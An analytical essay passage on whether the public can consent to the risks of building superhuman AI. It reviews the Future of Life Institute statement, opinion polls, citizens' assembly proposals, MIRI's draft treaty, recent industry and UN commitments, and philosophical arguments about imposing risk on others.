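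The strongest argument for asking for consent at release is that independent testers could have examined the actual system by then and told people about its abilities and faults. Ordinary users would also have a clearer idea of what they would gain. Asking at release suits dangers that come from public access, such as criminals using the system to plan an attack. But it would be too late if the developer had lost control of the system during training, or if thieves had copied it while the company was still using it internally.

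Asking for consent at release makes more sense for mosquitoes than for superhuman AI, because a good cage holds mosquitoes whether or not they carry a gene drive. If the law could require consent for superhuman AI only once, it should require it before the training run, even though people would know less about the system then. If it could require consent twice, the first decision could cover training under strict isolation, and the second could cover release after outsiders had tested the system. The developer would have to disclose its release plans when it first asked for consent, and consent to training would not count as consent to release.

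## Proposals to make permission a condition of building superhuman AI

The best-known demand for public permission to build superhuman AI is the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing such AI until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers will do so "safely and controllably". Two later proposals are more specific about who would decide. One would convene a world citizens' assembly, and the other would give most of the power to the governments of the United States and China.

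### A prohibition with two conditions

More than 71,000 people have signed the Statement, including many who agree on little else. Hardin's (2026) press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists as signatories the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, a papal adviser on AI, and Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* calls the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

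The Statement requires the public to agree but doesn't specify which public. A poll of Americans alone could stop most of the leading American companies from building superhuman AI, while Indonesians, who would bear the same risk, would have no say. The Statement also doesn't specify how much support counts as "strong", whether people would give it through a poll, a referendum or a parliament, or who would declare that scientists had reached a consensus. It doesn't list anything the public must be told, although a scientific consensus would at least give people a settled assessment to consider.

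The Statement is much clearer about refusal. The prohibition stays until both conditions are met, so silence and a split vote both count as a no. The public could keep out a system that every scientist thought safe, but its approval would not be enough while scientists still disagreed. The need for scientific agreement makes the Statement stricter than the Cartagena Protocol, which lets a government accept an organism despite uncertainty.

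The Statement also needs a test for when it applies. The Future of Life Institute's definition requires a system to be far better than every human at nearly all mental work, and a developer might learn that a system meets it only after training. A law would have to apply to something earlier and easier to measure, such as training runs above a certain size.

### What critics and defenders said

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, collects the first reactions to it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, called the Statement counterproductive. He argued that a worldwide prohibition would require a very powerful global authority, and that people who liked the Statement would not enjoy signing a plan to carry it out. He also couldn't see how existing research would continue under a rule of "until proven safe". Sriram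 Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and described the Statement as a "Stop AI" letter.

Scott Alexander, another blogger, replied that a vague statement of aims is useful because it shows people how many others share those aims, and they can work out the details afterwards. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, pointed out that reformers demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to implement.

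Ball has a good argument against treating the signatures as support for any particular treaty, but it is weaker against signing. People can say they have not given permission without first agreeing on how to enforce a refusal, just as a patient can turn down an operation without proposing another treatment.

Some defenders made the Statement sound milder than it is. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said in the press release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. But the Statement would also let the public refuse a system that met that requirement.

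Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, recalled hearing at the company that it had to "sell the public" on human-level AI or people would not let it build the technology. If the law required public consent, developers would have a strong incentive to spend heavily on winning it. Consent won through persuasion can still be valid, just as votes won through campaigning are. However, a company with billions of dollars could drown out its critics, so the rule would need limits on campaign spending and an independent source of information.

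### The 64% and the 5%

The Future of Life Institute released the Statement together with a poll of 2,000 adults in the United States, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of respondents thought that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% wanted it developed "as quickly as possible".

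Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which gives the full results, shows a smaller contrast. The 64% combines 30% who said "never" with about 34% who would accept superhuman AI once somebody had confirmed it was safe. The 5% excludes people who would let companies develop it through normal business processes. Including them, 16% were "bought in", and another 16% were ambiguous. A fairer comparison is therefore 64% against 16%, which is still four to one. Tegmark's claim in the press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" seems to count everyone outside the 5%, including people who had no firm opinion.

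Respondents first read a short description of superhuman AI. It listed what such a system could do and mentioned that many researchers think it could follow within weeks or months of AI that matches human experts. Respondents also read that supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. This is more background than most polls give, but it came from an organisation campaigning for a prohibition. Of the respondents, 67% called solving major scientific problems a good reason to build superhuman AI, and 66% called possible human extinction a good reason not to.

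Bryson Gillette also tested respondents on what AI can already do. Among those with high scores, 72% were not bought in, compared with 49% of those with low scores, so ignorance doesn't seem to explain the opposition. But people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert, some of whom earn their living from AI, were more favourable, with 46% supporting unrestricted development of advanced AI. Among people working in the field, 52% supported it.

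American respondents most often chose international scientific organisations and national regulators when asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI. Technology companies came fourth. Many respondents may therefore want someone other than the companies to decide, without wanting to decide themselves.

### Newer polls, and what they can show

Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national polls, all from the United States:

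| Pollster and date | Respondents | What the pollster asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January 2026 | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace? | Too quickly 59%, right pace 33%, too slowly 6% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should US companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | Stop 12%, slow down 43%, keep the pace 37%, speed up 7% |
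| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should US companies stop or slow down developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, keep the pace, or move faster? | Stop 30%, slow down 47%, keep the pace 14%, move faster 5% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, not fast enough 8% |
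| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | Too quickly 71%, right pace 21%, too slowly 1% |

The CBS and Quinnipiac polls took place about a week apart, but the share wanting companies to stop or slow down was 55% in the CBS poll and 77% in the Quinnipiac poll. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful" systems and offered a pause only until someone could evaluate their safety, which is easier to support than an open-ended stop. The polls may also have differed in other ways. Still, a government that chose the wording of a consent question would greatly influence the answer.

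None of the five polls asked whether companies should need permission, or mentioned superhuman AI. Frazier (2026) writes more generally in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls indicate only broadly how the public might judge particular proposals.

Pollsters can give respondents more than a one-line question. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from the American policy group AIPI, describes a survey of 1,007 likely voters that paired most policy options with the strongest objection to each. A 2025 University of Maryland survey of 1,202 American adults about autonomous weapons went further. Respondents read a briefing and arguments for and against a treaty banning these weapons, and experts on each side had checked the material. Afterwards, 74% favoured the treaty. A similar survey about superhuman AI would come closer to measuring informed opinion.

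Even a well-informed respondent has only expressed an opinion. Nobody in these samples had authority to bind anyone else, knew which system they were judging, or could set conditions or withdraw agreement later. Such polls are therefore better evidence that consent is missing than that people have given it. If 64% of Americans object, the Statement's "strong public buy-in" doesn't exist in the United States. But if 64% approved, a developer would still have to show that those people understood the risk, and would know nothing about the views of people in other countries.

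### A citizens' assembly to set the pace

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lottery to mirror a population, who learn about and discuss a question before making a recommendation or decision. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes one for frontier AI that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of developers and national governments. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs.

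In September 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace at the frontier, and Altman agreed within hours. But neither the AI companies nor the American and Chinese governments want to slow down first, because a rival might use the time to get ahead. The proposals start from this problem, which the heads of the companies have themselves described.

Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave and be certain of catching a hare, which is a smaller meal. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only out of fear that the others will.

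Suppose a government values a shared slowdown at 10, racing ahead at 6 whatever its rival does, and slowing down alone at 0. It should then slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do the same. Nobody has to force it, as long as somebody can raise its confidence above that threshold. That requires verification and a witness whom every side believes. The companies have promised outside evaluators access like an employee's, but evaluators whom a company engages, and who apply its own safety thresholds, won't reassure a foreign government.

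The argument depends on governments preferring the shared slowdown. According to Hendrix, President Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". A government that values winning at 12 would race even if it were certain that its rival would stop. An assembly could help two governments that want to slow down but don't trust each other. If one of them wants to win, the assembly would first have to change that government's mind, perhaps by influencing its voters.

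### Selection, powers and enforcement

Landemore's August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes steps toward a global assembly. Because time may be short, AI companies would first ask hundreds of millions of their users what AI should do and what it should never do. AI models would turn the answers into a draft within months, and people would then debate the draft online in real time. Finally, local and national assemblies, combined with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. Landemore thinks the United Nations would be the natural body to convene it.

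The opening consultation would be a poor way to obtain consent. It would reach only people who use these products, and the companies asking for their views want to build the technology. Target Malaria had a similar conflict of interest when it surveyed the villagers whose agreement it needed. Landemore concedes that the draft would have limited legitimacy. She cites an investigation by The Economist of 25 leading AI models, whose answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person in the 88 countries compared. Such a model could distort people's answers when summarising them. Landemore would add the later stages partly to correct for this.

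The final text would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but governments and campaigners invoke. Those who refused to take part could lose some diplomatic credibility and access to joint safety research and favourable chip deals. These penalties might work on a middle-sized country that needs foreign chips, but they look much weaker against the United States, where many leading developers and chip designers are based.

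Under this design, the assembly's members would be well informed and would speak for far more people than any government does. But a developer could legally start its training run even if they refused, so in legal terms this is consultation. It could become consent if the governments that control the computing power promised beforehand to follow the result, as the NWMO promised to accept a refusal from Ignace.

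The assembly would also need a question it could answer in time. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency and later review whether they acted legitimately. Something similar might work for training runs. Members could set the conditions for permission once and leave officials to apply them, instead of meeting whenever a company wanted to train a model.

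### What earlier assemblies achieved

People from many countries can deliberate together. In 2022 Meta, working with Stanford University, brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. It held two smaller forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a post by a supporter of government by lottery, counts ten European Citizens' Panels with about 2,000 randomly selected members in total.

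Getting anyone to act on the results is harder. Meta chose the questions for its forums and decided what to do with the answers. A Global Assembly of 100 people, drawn by lottery from around the world, presented a declaration to the UN climate conference in Glasgow in 2021, but governments did not have to follow it. Ireland's assembly on abortion had more influence because its proposal went to a referendum, where voters approved it in 2018.

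Supporters have also struggled to establish a permanent assembly. An earlier article by Landemore, published by Democracy Without Borders, described plans to launch one at a UN summit in September 2024. The following March, Patel and Wilson (2025) wrote in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that work to set one up was under way, with climate as its first subject. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign launched in 2026, aims to make citizens' deliberation part of the UN's talks on AI governance. None of these bodies has had the power to stop a technology, so their record is little guide to how well an assembly would use that power, or whether a government would respect its decision.

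### The MIRI draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, has written the most detailed plan for a prohibition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) presents the plan as one way to carry out the Statement. The draft treaty would halt development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing systems.

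An Executive Council would run the agreement, starting with two members, the United States and China. Both must agree to every initiative, and either can veto the decisions of a technical body that handles daily work. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a computer performs. This limit would exclude models such as DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with about four times as many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval, but smaller ones don't. Further training of an existing model has a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP.

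Suppose an Indian company wants to train a translation model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP. India must report the run before it starts and give the technical body access to all the code and training data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data centre, must then approve the run in writing (Article IV). Either can refuse or demand changes. The company may use only training methods on an approved list, and the technical body can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

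This is a real consent regime with a veto, and silence doesn't count as consent. The inspectors see far more than an importing government learns from a notification about waste or seeds. But India has no vote on an American run of the same size. The public has no right to the information, although the technical body's director may publish it if that seems necessary to reduce the risk of extinction (Article XIII).

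### How the parties would check compliance

Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, so the draft would have governments find existing chips and track new ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full rated speed, they would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, and longer in practice, but they could perform 10²² in little more than a week. Someone could therefore carry out a run that needed approval without using a monitored facility.

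Better training methods also make the limits less safe over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 9 × 10²⁴ operations today could be trained within the ceiling in two years. The draft therefore bans research that makes AI more capable or reduces the computation needed to train it. Governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and protect whistleblowers.

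The parties could also request inspections of suspicious sites, with access within 24 hours. But each inspection would need the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block a visit to its own data centre. Both would run separate intelligence operations to check on each other, which would reduce this problem but not remove it. A small country that suspected one of them of cheating could request an inspection but could not force one.

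### Ending the halt

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Researchers would need to have spent years successfully solving problems in controlling AI, and experts would need to agree that the methods would work on superhuman systems. The conditions also include strong protection against misuse and a cautious development project under global monitoring. World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

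The Statement requires both scientific consensus and public buy-in, but the plan for implementing it requires only the consensus. This omission matters little during the halt, which protects every country from the same danger whether or not anyone has asked its people. It would matter a great deal afterwards, because the Executive Council can revise the agreement while other parties may recommend amendments, so Washington and Beijing would have most of the control over when the world took the risk. A referendum or a vote by all the parties could be added at that point without slowing down the halt.

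### States that say no

Countries that join but don't sit on the council can raise complaints, request inspections and attend some of its discussions by invitation. In return for joining, they get access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that stay out lose access to advanced chips and may face sanctions.

If sanctions fail, Article XII would let a party sabotage computers or bomb a data centre as a last resort to prevent superhuman AI, even in a country that never signed. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the council would review it. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and lawyers disagree strongly about how far it permits force against a threat that hasn't yet appeared.

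Ball's warning applies to this part of the draft, because many people who signed one sentence about public buy-in would not sign a plan for airstrikes. But there is also a serious case for global enforcement. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause without enforcement elsewhere might gain a couple of years. If one country can endanger everyone, letting it opt out lets it decide for everyone else. A state outside the council could still reasonably ask why two governments that had led the race should police it.

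*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) raises another objection. It says that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues much less fully for a treaty as the best remedy, or for adopting one immediately, than for the danger. The draft agreement answers part of this. For example, it rejects waiting because nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous. But it also accepts that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist, and proposes starting with smaller steps.

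### What companies and governments have accepted

The measures adopted or offered by late 2026 are much weaker. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which company executives signed with Trump in September, as "focused mainly on self-regulation". Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six American companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Other governments have no role in choosing the auditors or stopping a project.

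Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". These commitments could give a foreign government useful information, but they don't give it any power to refuse consent, and neither the United States nor China signed.

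OpenAI's leaders proposed on 30 November that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, according to another report by The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. This resembles asking for consent in stages, before the danger has fully developed. But the companies would be making the agreement among themselves, and each wants to keep building. For the public to have a say, an outside body would have to set the limits and judge the safeguards.

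On the same day, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. So a leading developer can postpone a major training run when it chooses to. A legal waiting period would probably have to be longer, since the Basel Convention gives even a transit state 60 days to reply. Nobody outside Anthropic could have required or extended the delay.

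State laws create duties that a company can't drop when it changes its mind. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and The Paypers explains in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Readers in New York or Nairobi can study a published framework but can't use it to stop a training run, because the law requires developers to disclose information, not to get permission.

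The Future of Life Institute wants governments to go further. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, calls on every country to license AI systems both before development and before release, and to exclude from its market companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. A government without an AI industry could use the second measure. If a large group of countries closed their markets together, a developer might change its plans to keep their customers. This would give the countries economic leverage but not a right to refuse, and it would work best for those whose customers matter most to the developer.

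### The call for a global framework

At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop, within a year, a broader framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that governments could start with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements.

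Guterres has also said that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). This principle would cover every country if the risk is global. The next day he told the Security Council that a UN scientific panel gives all countries the same evidence and that the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives each of them a voice, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

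Shared evidence would be a large improvement for governments that can't test these systems themselves. But a voice would give them only what Spain had in the Lake Lanoux dispute, which was a right to be consulted without a veto. Unless the framework includes rules for what happens when a country objects, developers and their home governments could listen to every objection and continue building.

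Poorer countries may want more than a right to refuse. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said at the summit that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed shared regional pools of chips and an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. These governments would find it easier to support a permission rule for superhuman AI if the rule did not restrict ordinary AI and helped them obtain it.

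The timetable is tight, and Guterres's term ends in December 2026, before the work would be finished. Aguirre reports that 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared in September that AI must stay under human control, and that the next day Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. The other governments could still write a framework without the United States, but it would have no authority over many of the companies most likely to build superhuman AI.

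## Whether anyone can consent to a risk that falls on everyone

Polls, citizens' assemblies and treaty councils would all let some people accept the danger of superhuman AI on behalf of everyone else. But hospitals don't operate on a patient who refuses surgery, even if the rest of the ward is in favour. If consent has to mean what it means in a hospital, perhaps nobody can give it for the whole world, and critics who demand that AI developers obtain it are asking for the impossible. Philosophers have long disagreed about when people may put others at risk, but they have mostly considered risks from cars and factories.

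### Whether a risk can wrong someone it never harms

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström imagines a family in a taxi that reaches a drawbridge just as it starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The family says no. If the driver instead jumped without asking and landed safely, most passengers would still feel that he had wronged them.

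The moral case for requiring permission to build superhuman AI extends this reaction to the whole world:

1. Everyone has a right that others not kill or seriously harm them.
2. The right also covers serious risks, so a person who takes such a risk with someone else's life wrongs them even if nothing goes wrong.
3. Building superhuman AI would put everyone alive at serious risk.
4. Most of these people have not agreed to it.

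If all four are true and nothing other than consent can justify the risk, a developer that builds such a system wrongs most of the world, even if the system turns out to be harmless.

The second premise is the controversial one, although many philosophers accept it (Smith 2024, *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*). The alternative is to judge actions only by how they turn out. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) gives the example of an engineer who decides not to reinforce a bridge before a very heavy load crosses it. The bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing, but it holds. If only the outcome matters, she was right not to reinforce it, which hardly anyone would accept. Judging by outcomes also gives her no guidance when she has to decide.

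But the right can't cover every risk, or nobody could drive through an inhabited town. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a probability of harm could be and still violate someone's rights. He doubted that the natural-rights tradition could draw this line in a principled way. The tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so it has no minimum harm from which to derive a minimum probability. McCarthy's *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* starts from the view that some risks need the other person's consent and others don't. That is surely right, but it doesn't settle which risks need consent.

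For superhuman AI, the exact position of the line matters less. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit for a technology that threatens the species. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if progress is rapid. Their catastrophe was less severe than extinction, but their estimate is so far above Price's limit that it would exceed almost any reasonable line.

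Even if each new model adds only a little risk, the total can become large. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction for the benefits of advanced AI, including protection from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, the chance of extinction would exceed 50% after 35 releases. Anyone asking for permission would therefore have to describe the total risk of the models they expect to build, as well as the risk of the next one.

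### A veto for every person

The simplest way to respect the right would be to ask each person for consent. Hansson objects that this would create a "society of stalemates", in which people could block each other's ordinary activities. Anyone could forbid a neighbour to drive, and the neighbour could forbid them to heat their house with coal. Superhuman AI would face the same problem, because even if only one person in a billion refused, about eight people could each stop the project.

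However, Hansson's argument concerns the thousands of small risks that people impose on each other every day. A rule that gave everyone a veto only over threats to human survival would still allow cars and coal fires, and society would carry on much as before. The better objection is that one person could decide for eight billion others, perhaps for a foolish reason. Häggström concedes that requiring universal consent would amount to a ban, which he thinks goes a bit too far.

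This is a good reason to reject a unanimity requirement, which would let one objector decide for everyone. But it doesn't show that developers may go ahead without any permission, since the head of an AI company shouldn't decide for everyone either.

Hansson would not call any rule weaker than a personal veto "informed consent". According to Häggström, Hansson wrote in 2006 that such a rule "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". He is right that a vote differs from consent. A patient who consents gives up her complaint that the surgeon cut her open, whereas people who lose a vote still have their complaint. At most, the vote makes the decision binding on them, as it does with a tax they opposed. "Collective permission" would be a more accurate name, and the Saramaka or the voters of Ignace could give it.

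Critics of group consent also say that organisers often can't tell who is affected. This is a real problem for a factory or a gene drive, but not for a risk that falls on everyone. A more worrying problem is that consent usually means accepting or rejecting a finished proposal. The public might prefer to help choose among alternatives, such as narrower systems, before a developer has designed anything.

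### Paying for the risk, or sharing it fairly

A developer might be able to justify the risk without anyone's consent. Nozick considers whether society should forbid a risky action, allow it if the person responsible compensates those harmed, or allow it if they compensate everyone they put at risk. He would permit compensation instead of prior consent only where getting consent is impossible or very expensive, and he doesn't think a victim's refusal makes it impossible.

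Compensating only the victims works for broken windows but less well for deaths. Nozick suggests a partial remedy. If the law promised a payment to the estate of anyone killed, people could sell their right to that payment and enjoy the money while they were alive. A company would buy many of these rights and collect on the few that paid out. But human extinction would kill the buyers too, so the rights would be worthless.

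The developer would therefore have to pay everyone in advance. Paying each of eight billion people just $1,000 would cost $8 trillion, and people who couldn't refuse the deal still would not have consented to it.

Nozick also discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Charles Fried, who thought people would agree to let each other impose "normal" risks of death. Drivers endanger pedestrians, but most pedestrians gain a similar freedom to do risky things themselves. Superhuman AI doesn't fit this bargain, because a few companies would impose the risk and almost everyone else would only bear it.

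Hansson develops the idea of a fair exchange further by allowing a risk only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that benefits the person exposed to it. The system must be equitable because a society could otherwise give all its dangerous jobs to a lower class that was only slightly better off than it would be without any society. He rejects the usual test in risk analysis, whether total benefits exceed total risks. Under that test, a Swedish factory could pollute its neighbours' air as long as the whole country gained enough money. He also rejects a rule that every single risk must benefit the person exposed to it, because that would stop nearly all traffic.

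Hansson's rule is a serious alternative to consent because a developer could, in principle, satisfy it without asking anybody. The company would have to show that a farmer in Malawi gains more from superhuman AI than she risks, and that she gets a fair share of the benefits. Nobody has set up a system that guarantees her that share. Someone would also have to judge what counts as fair, and a company with billions of dollars at stake is badly placed to do it. That is a good reason to make the decision publicly, even if each person's consent isn't required.

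### Majorities and governments

In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to recent essays by Nick Bostrom and Dario Amodei, Häggström asks for consent from "a solid majority of the world's population". In his earlier paper, he called for elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and said neither condition had been met.

A majority vote treats people equally and prevents a single objector from blocking the decision. But if 60% of the world voted yes, 3.2 billion people would face the danger against their will. Democracies can usually defend such results because the losing side can campaign to reverse them at the next election, but there might be no next election if the world lost control of a superhuman AI. This supports requiring far more than half the votes to accept the risk, even though a high threshold favours refusal.

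Another possibility is to give more votes to people with more at stake. This would make sense for a polluting factory, where the people next door have more to lose than those on the other side of the country. It would change little for superhuman AI, because everyone's life would be at risk.

Governments already accept many obligations for their citizens by signing treaties, so they are the most practical substitute for a world vote. Voters can usually punish a government that decides badly, but only if they survive the decision. Some governments have never won a free election. A government may also gain from agreeing to the risk, as Guinea-Bissau nearly did with foreign waste. A government's refusal is easier to defend than its permission, because a later government can reverse the refusal if the system becomes safer.

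These are problems with particular voting rules and governments. They suggest that permitting the risk requires broader support than refusing it, but they don't show that collective permission is impossible.

### What reasonable people would accept

Some philosophers ask what people would agree to if they were reasonable, rather than relying on a vote. John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing their own position in it. This approach could justify a risk even if some actual people objected.

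Hansson answers that reasonable people use different rules for deciding under risk, and the debate about Rawls never produced one that everybody would have to adopt. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, unintentionally provides a good example. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superhuman AI would raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that the AI kills everyone, launching it increases average life expectancy when

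(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If the AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33%.

Someone who wants to maximise their expected years of life should therefore accept terrible odds, while someone who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome would refuse a 1% risk. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, so the result depends on which of them the philosopher calls reasonable. Bostrom himself notes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die at once. In his models, the best wait is somewhat longer when people are more risk-averse.

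Häggström expects that most people would reject even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. That is a guess, but anyone could check it by asking people. Doctors rely on what an unconscious patient would have wanted because they can't ask her, but most of the people whom superhuman AI would endanger can be asked.

### Whether using a chatbot counts as agreeing

The popularity of AI products doesn't show that their users consent to what AI companies are doing, though some people treat it as consent. ChatGPT had 100 million active users two months after its launch, but many users know little about the risks. Others feel they have to use AI because they would be at a disadvantage at work without it, just as some people stay on social media that they wish nobody had invented.

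Even a well-informed and willing chatbot user has agreed only to use that product. A person who asks a chatbot to translate a letter has not agreed to the construction of a system that outperforms humans at everything. Under the OECD's waste rules, a government's silence counts as consent only after it has received a notification. Chatbot users have received no comparable notification about superhuman AI. People who have never used a chatbot would face the same danger, and nobody can infer their consent from use.

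### Agreeing to something nobody can predict

Surgeons can usually tell a patient what they plan to do and what tends to go wrong. *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024) describes AI systems that can't be explained this way in advance, because they can change how they work over time. People who agree to such a system can't know what it will later become, a problem the article calls "radical ignorance". The article is about products and services that people sign up for, but superhuman AI would make the problem worse, since it could think of plans that no human had considered.

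Unlike the objection about vetoes, this one applies to every form of consent. A majority of the world's people would be as ignorant of the risk as a single voter, and better briefings wouldn't help if the experts didn't understand it either. But even if the objection succeeded, developers would not be free to proceed, just as a surgeon who can't explain an operation doesn't gain the right to perform it without the patient's consent.

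The article argues that people can give valid consent in some other situations where they are just as ignorant, because institutions protect their autonomy. The first human trial of a new drug seems a good example. Nobody can tell a volunteer exactly what the drug will do to her, but she knows this, an ethics committee has reviewed the trial, doctors are watching for side effects, and she can leave.

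Much of this could work for superhuman AI. The public could learn how uncertain the experts are, and independent reviewers could examine a developer's plans. Voters wouldn't have to understand the technical details to decide whether they want this kind of AI. The volunteer's freedom to leave would be hard to copy. People could withdraw permission for a training run as long as somebody could still switch off the computers, but not after the system had escaped.

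A patient who consents to an irreversible operation risks her own life, and her surgeon can usually estimate the odds. A majority that approved the release of a system nobody knew how to control would be risking other people's lives at unknown odds. Radical ignorance is a convincing objection to that decision, whoever makes it. It is a much weaker objection to permitting a small, isolated training run that outsiders can stop.

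### Children and people not yet born

About a quarter of the people alive are under 15. In medicine, parents usually decide for young children and are expected to choose what is best for the child. Parents could also vote with their children in mind, though those who wanted a cure for themselves would have a conflict of interest. Nozick noticed a similar unfairness in Fried's exchange of risks. A child killed by a driver never gets to enjoy the freedom that was supposed to make the exchange fair.

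Future people are harder to include in a consent requirement. In *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons* (2008), Gunderson says the debate about whether future generations would consent to inherited genetic changes is "mired in philosophical confusion". Most bioethicists base informed consent on individual autonomy, and people who don't exist yet have no choices to respect or override. He concludes that informed consent gives no reason to restrict such engineering.

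The same reasoning applies to superhuman AI, and no voting rule avoids it. So consent can't be the only test of whether a risk is acceptable. People alive today may still have a duty to consider the interests of future people, just as a trustee can protect a baby's inheritance without the baby's agreement.

Counting future people's interests can change the result enormously. Häggström gives the example of a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, which amounts to 8,000 expected deaths among people alive now. If the calculation includes the 10 million billion people who might one day live on Earth, according to an older estimate by Bostrom, the expected loss is 10 billion lives. Häggström still considers including them unnecessary, because a danger to everyone alive today is reason enough to act.

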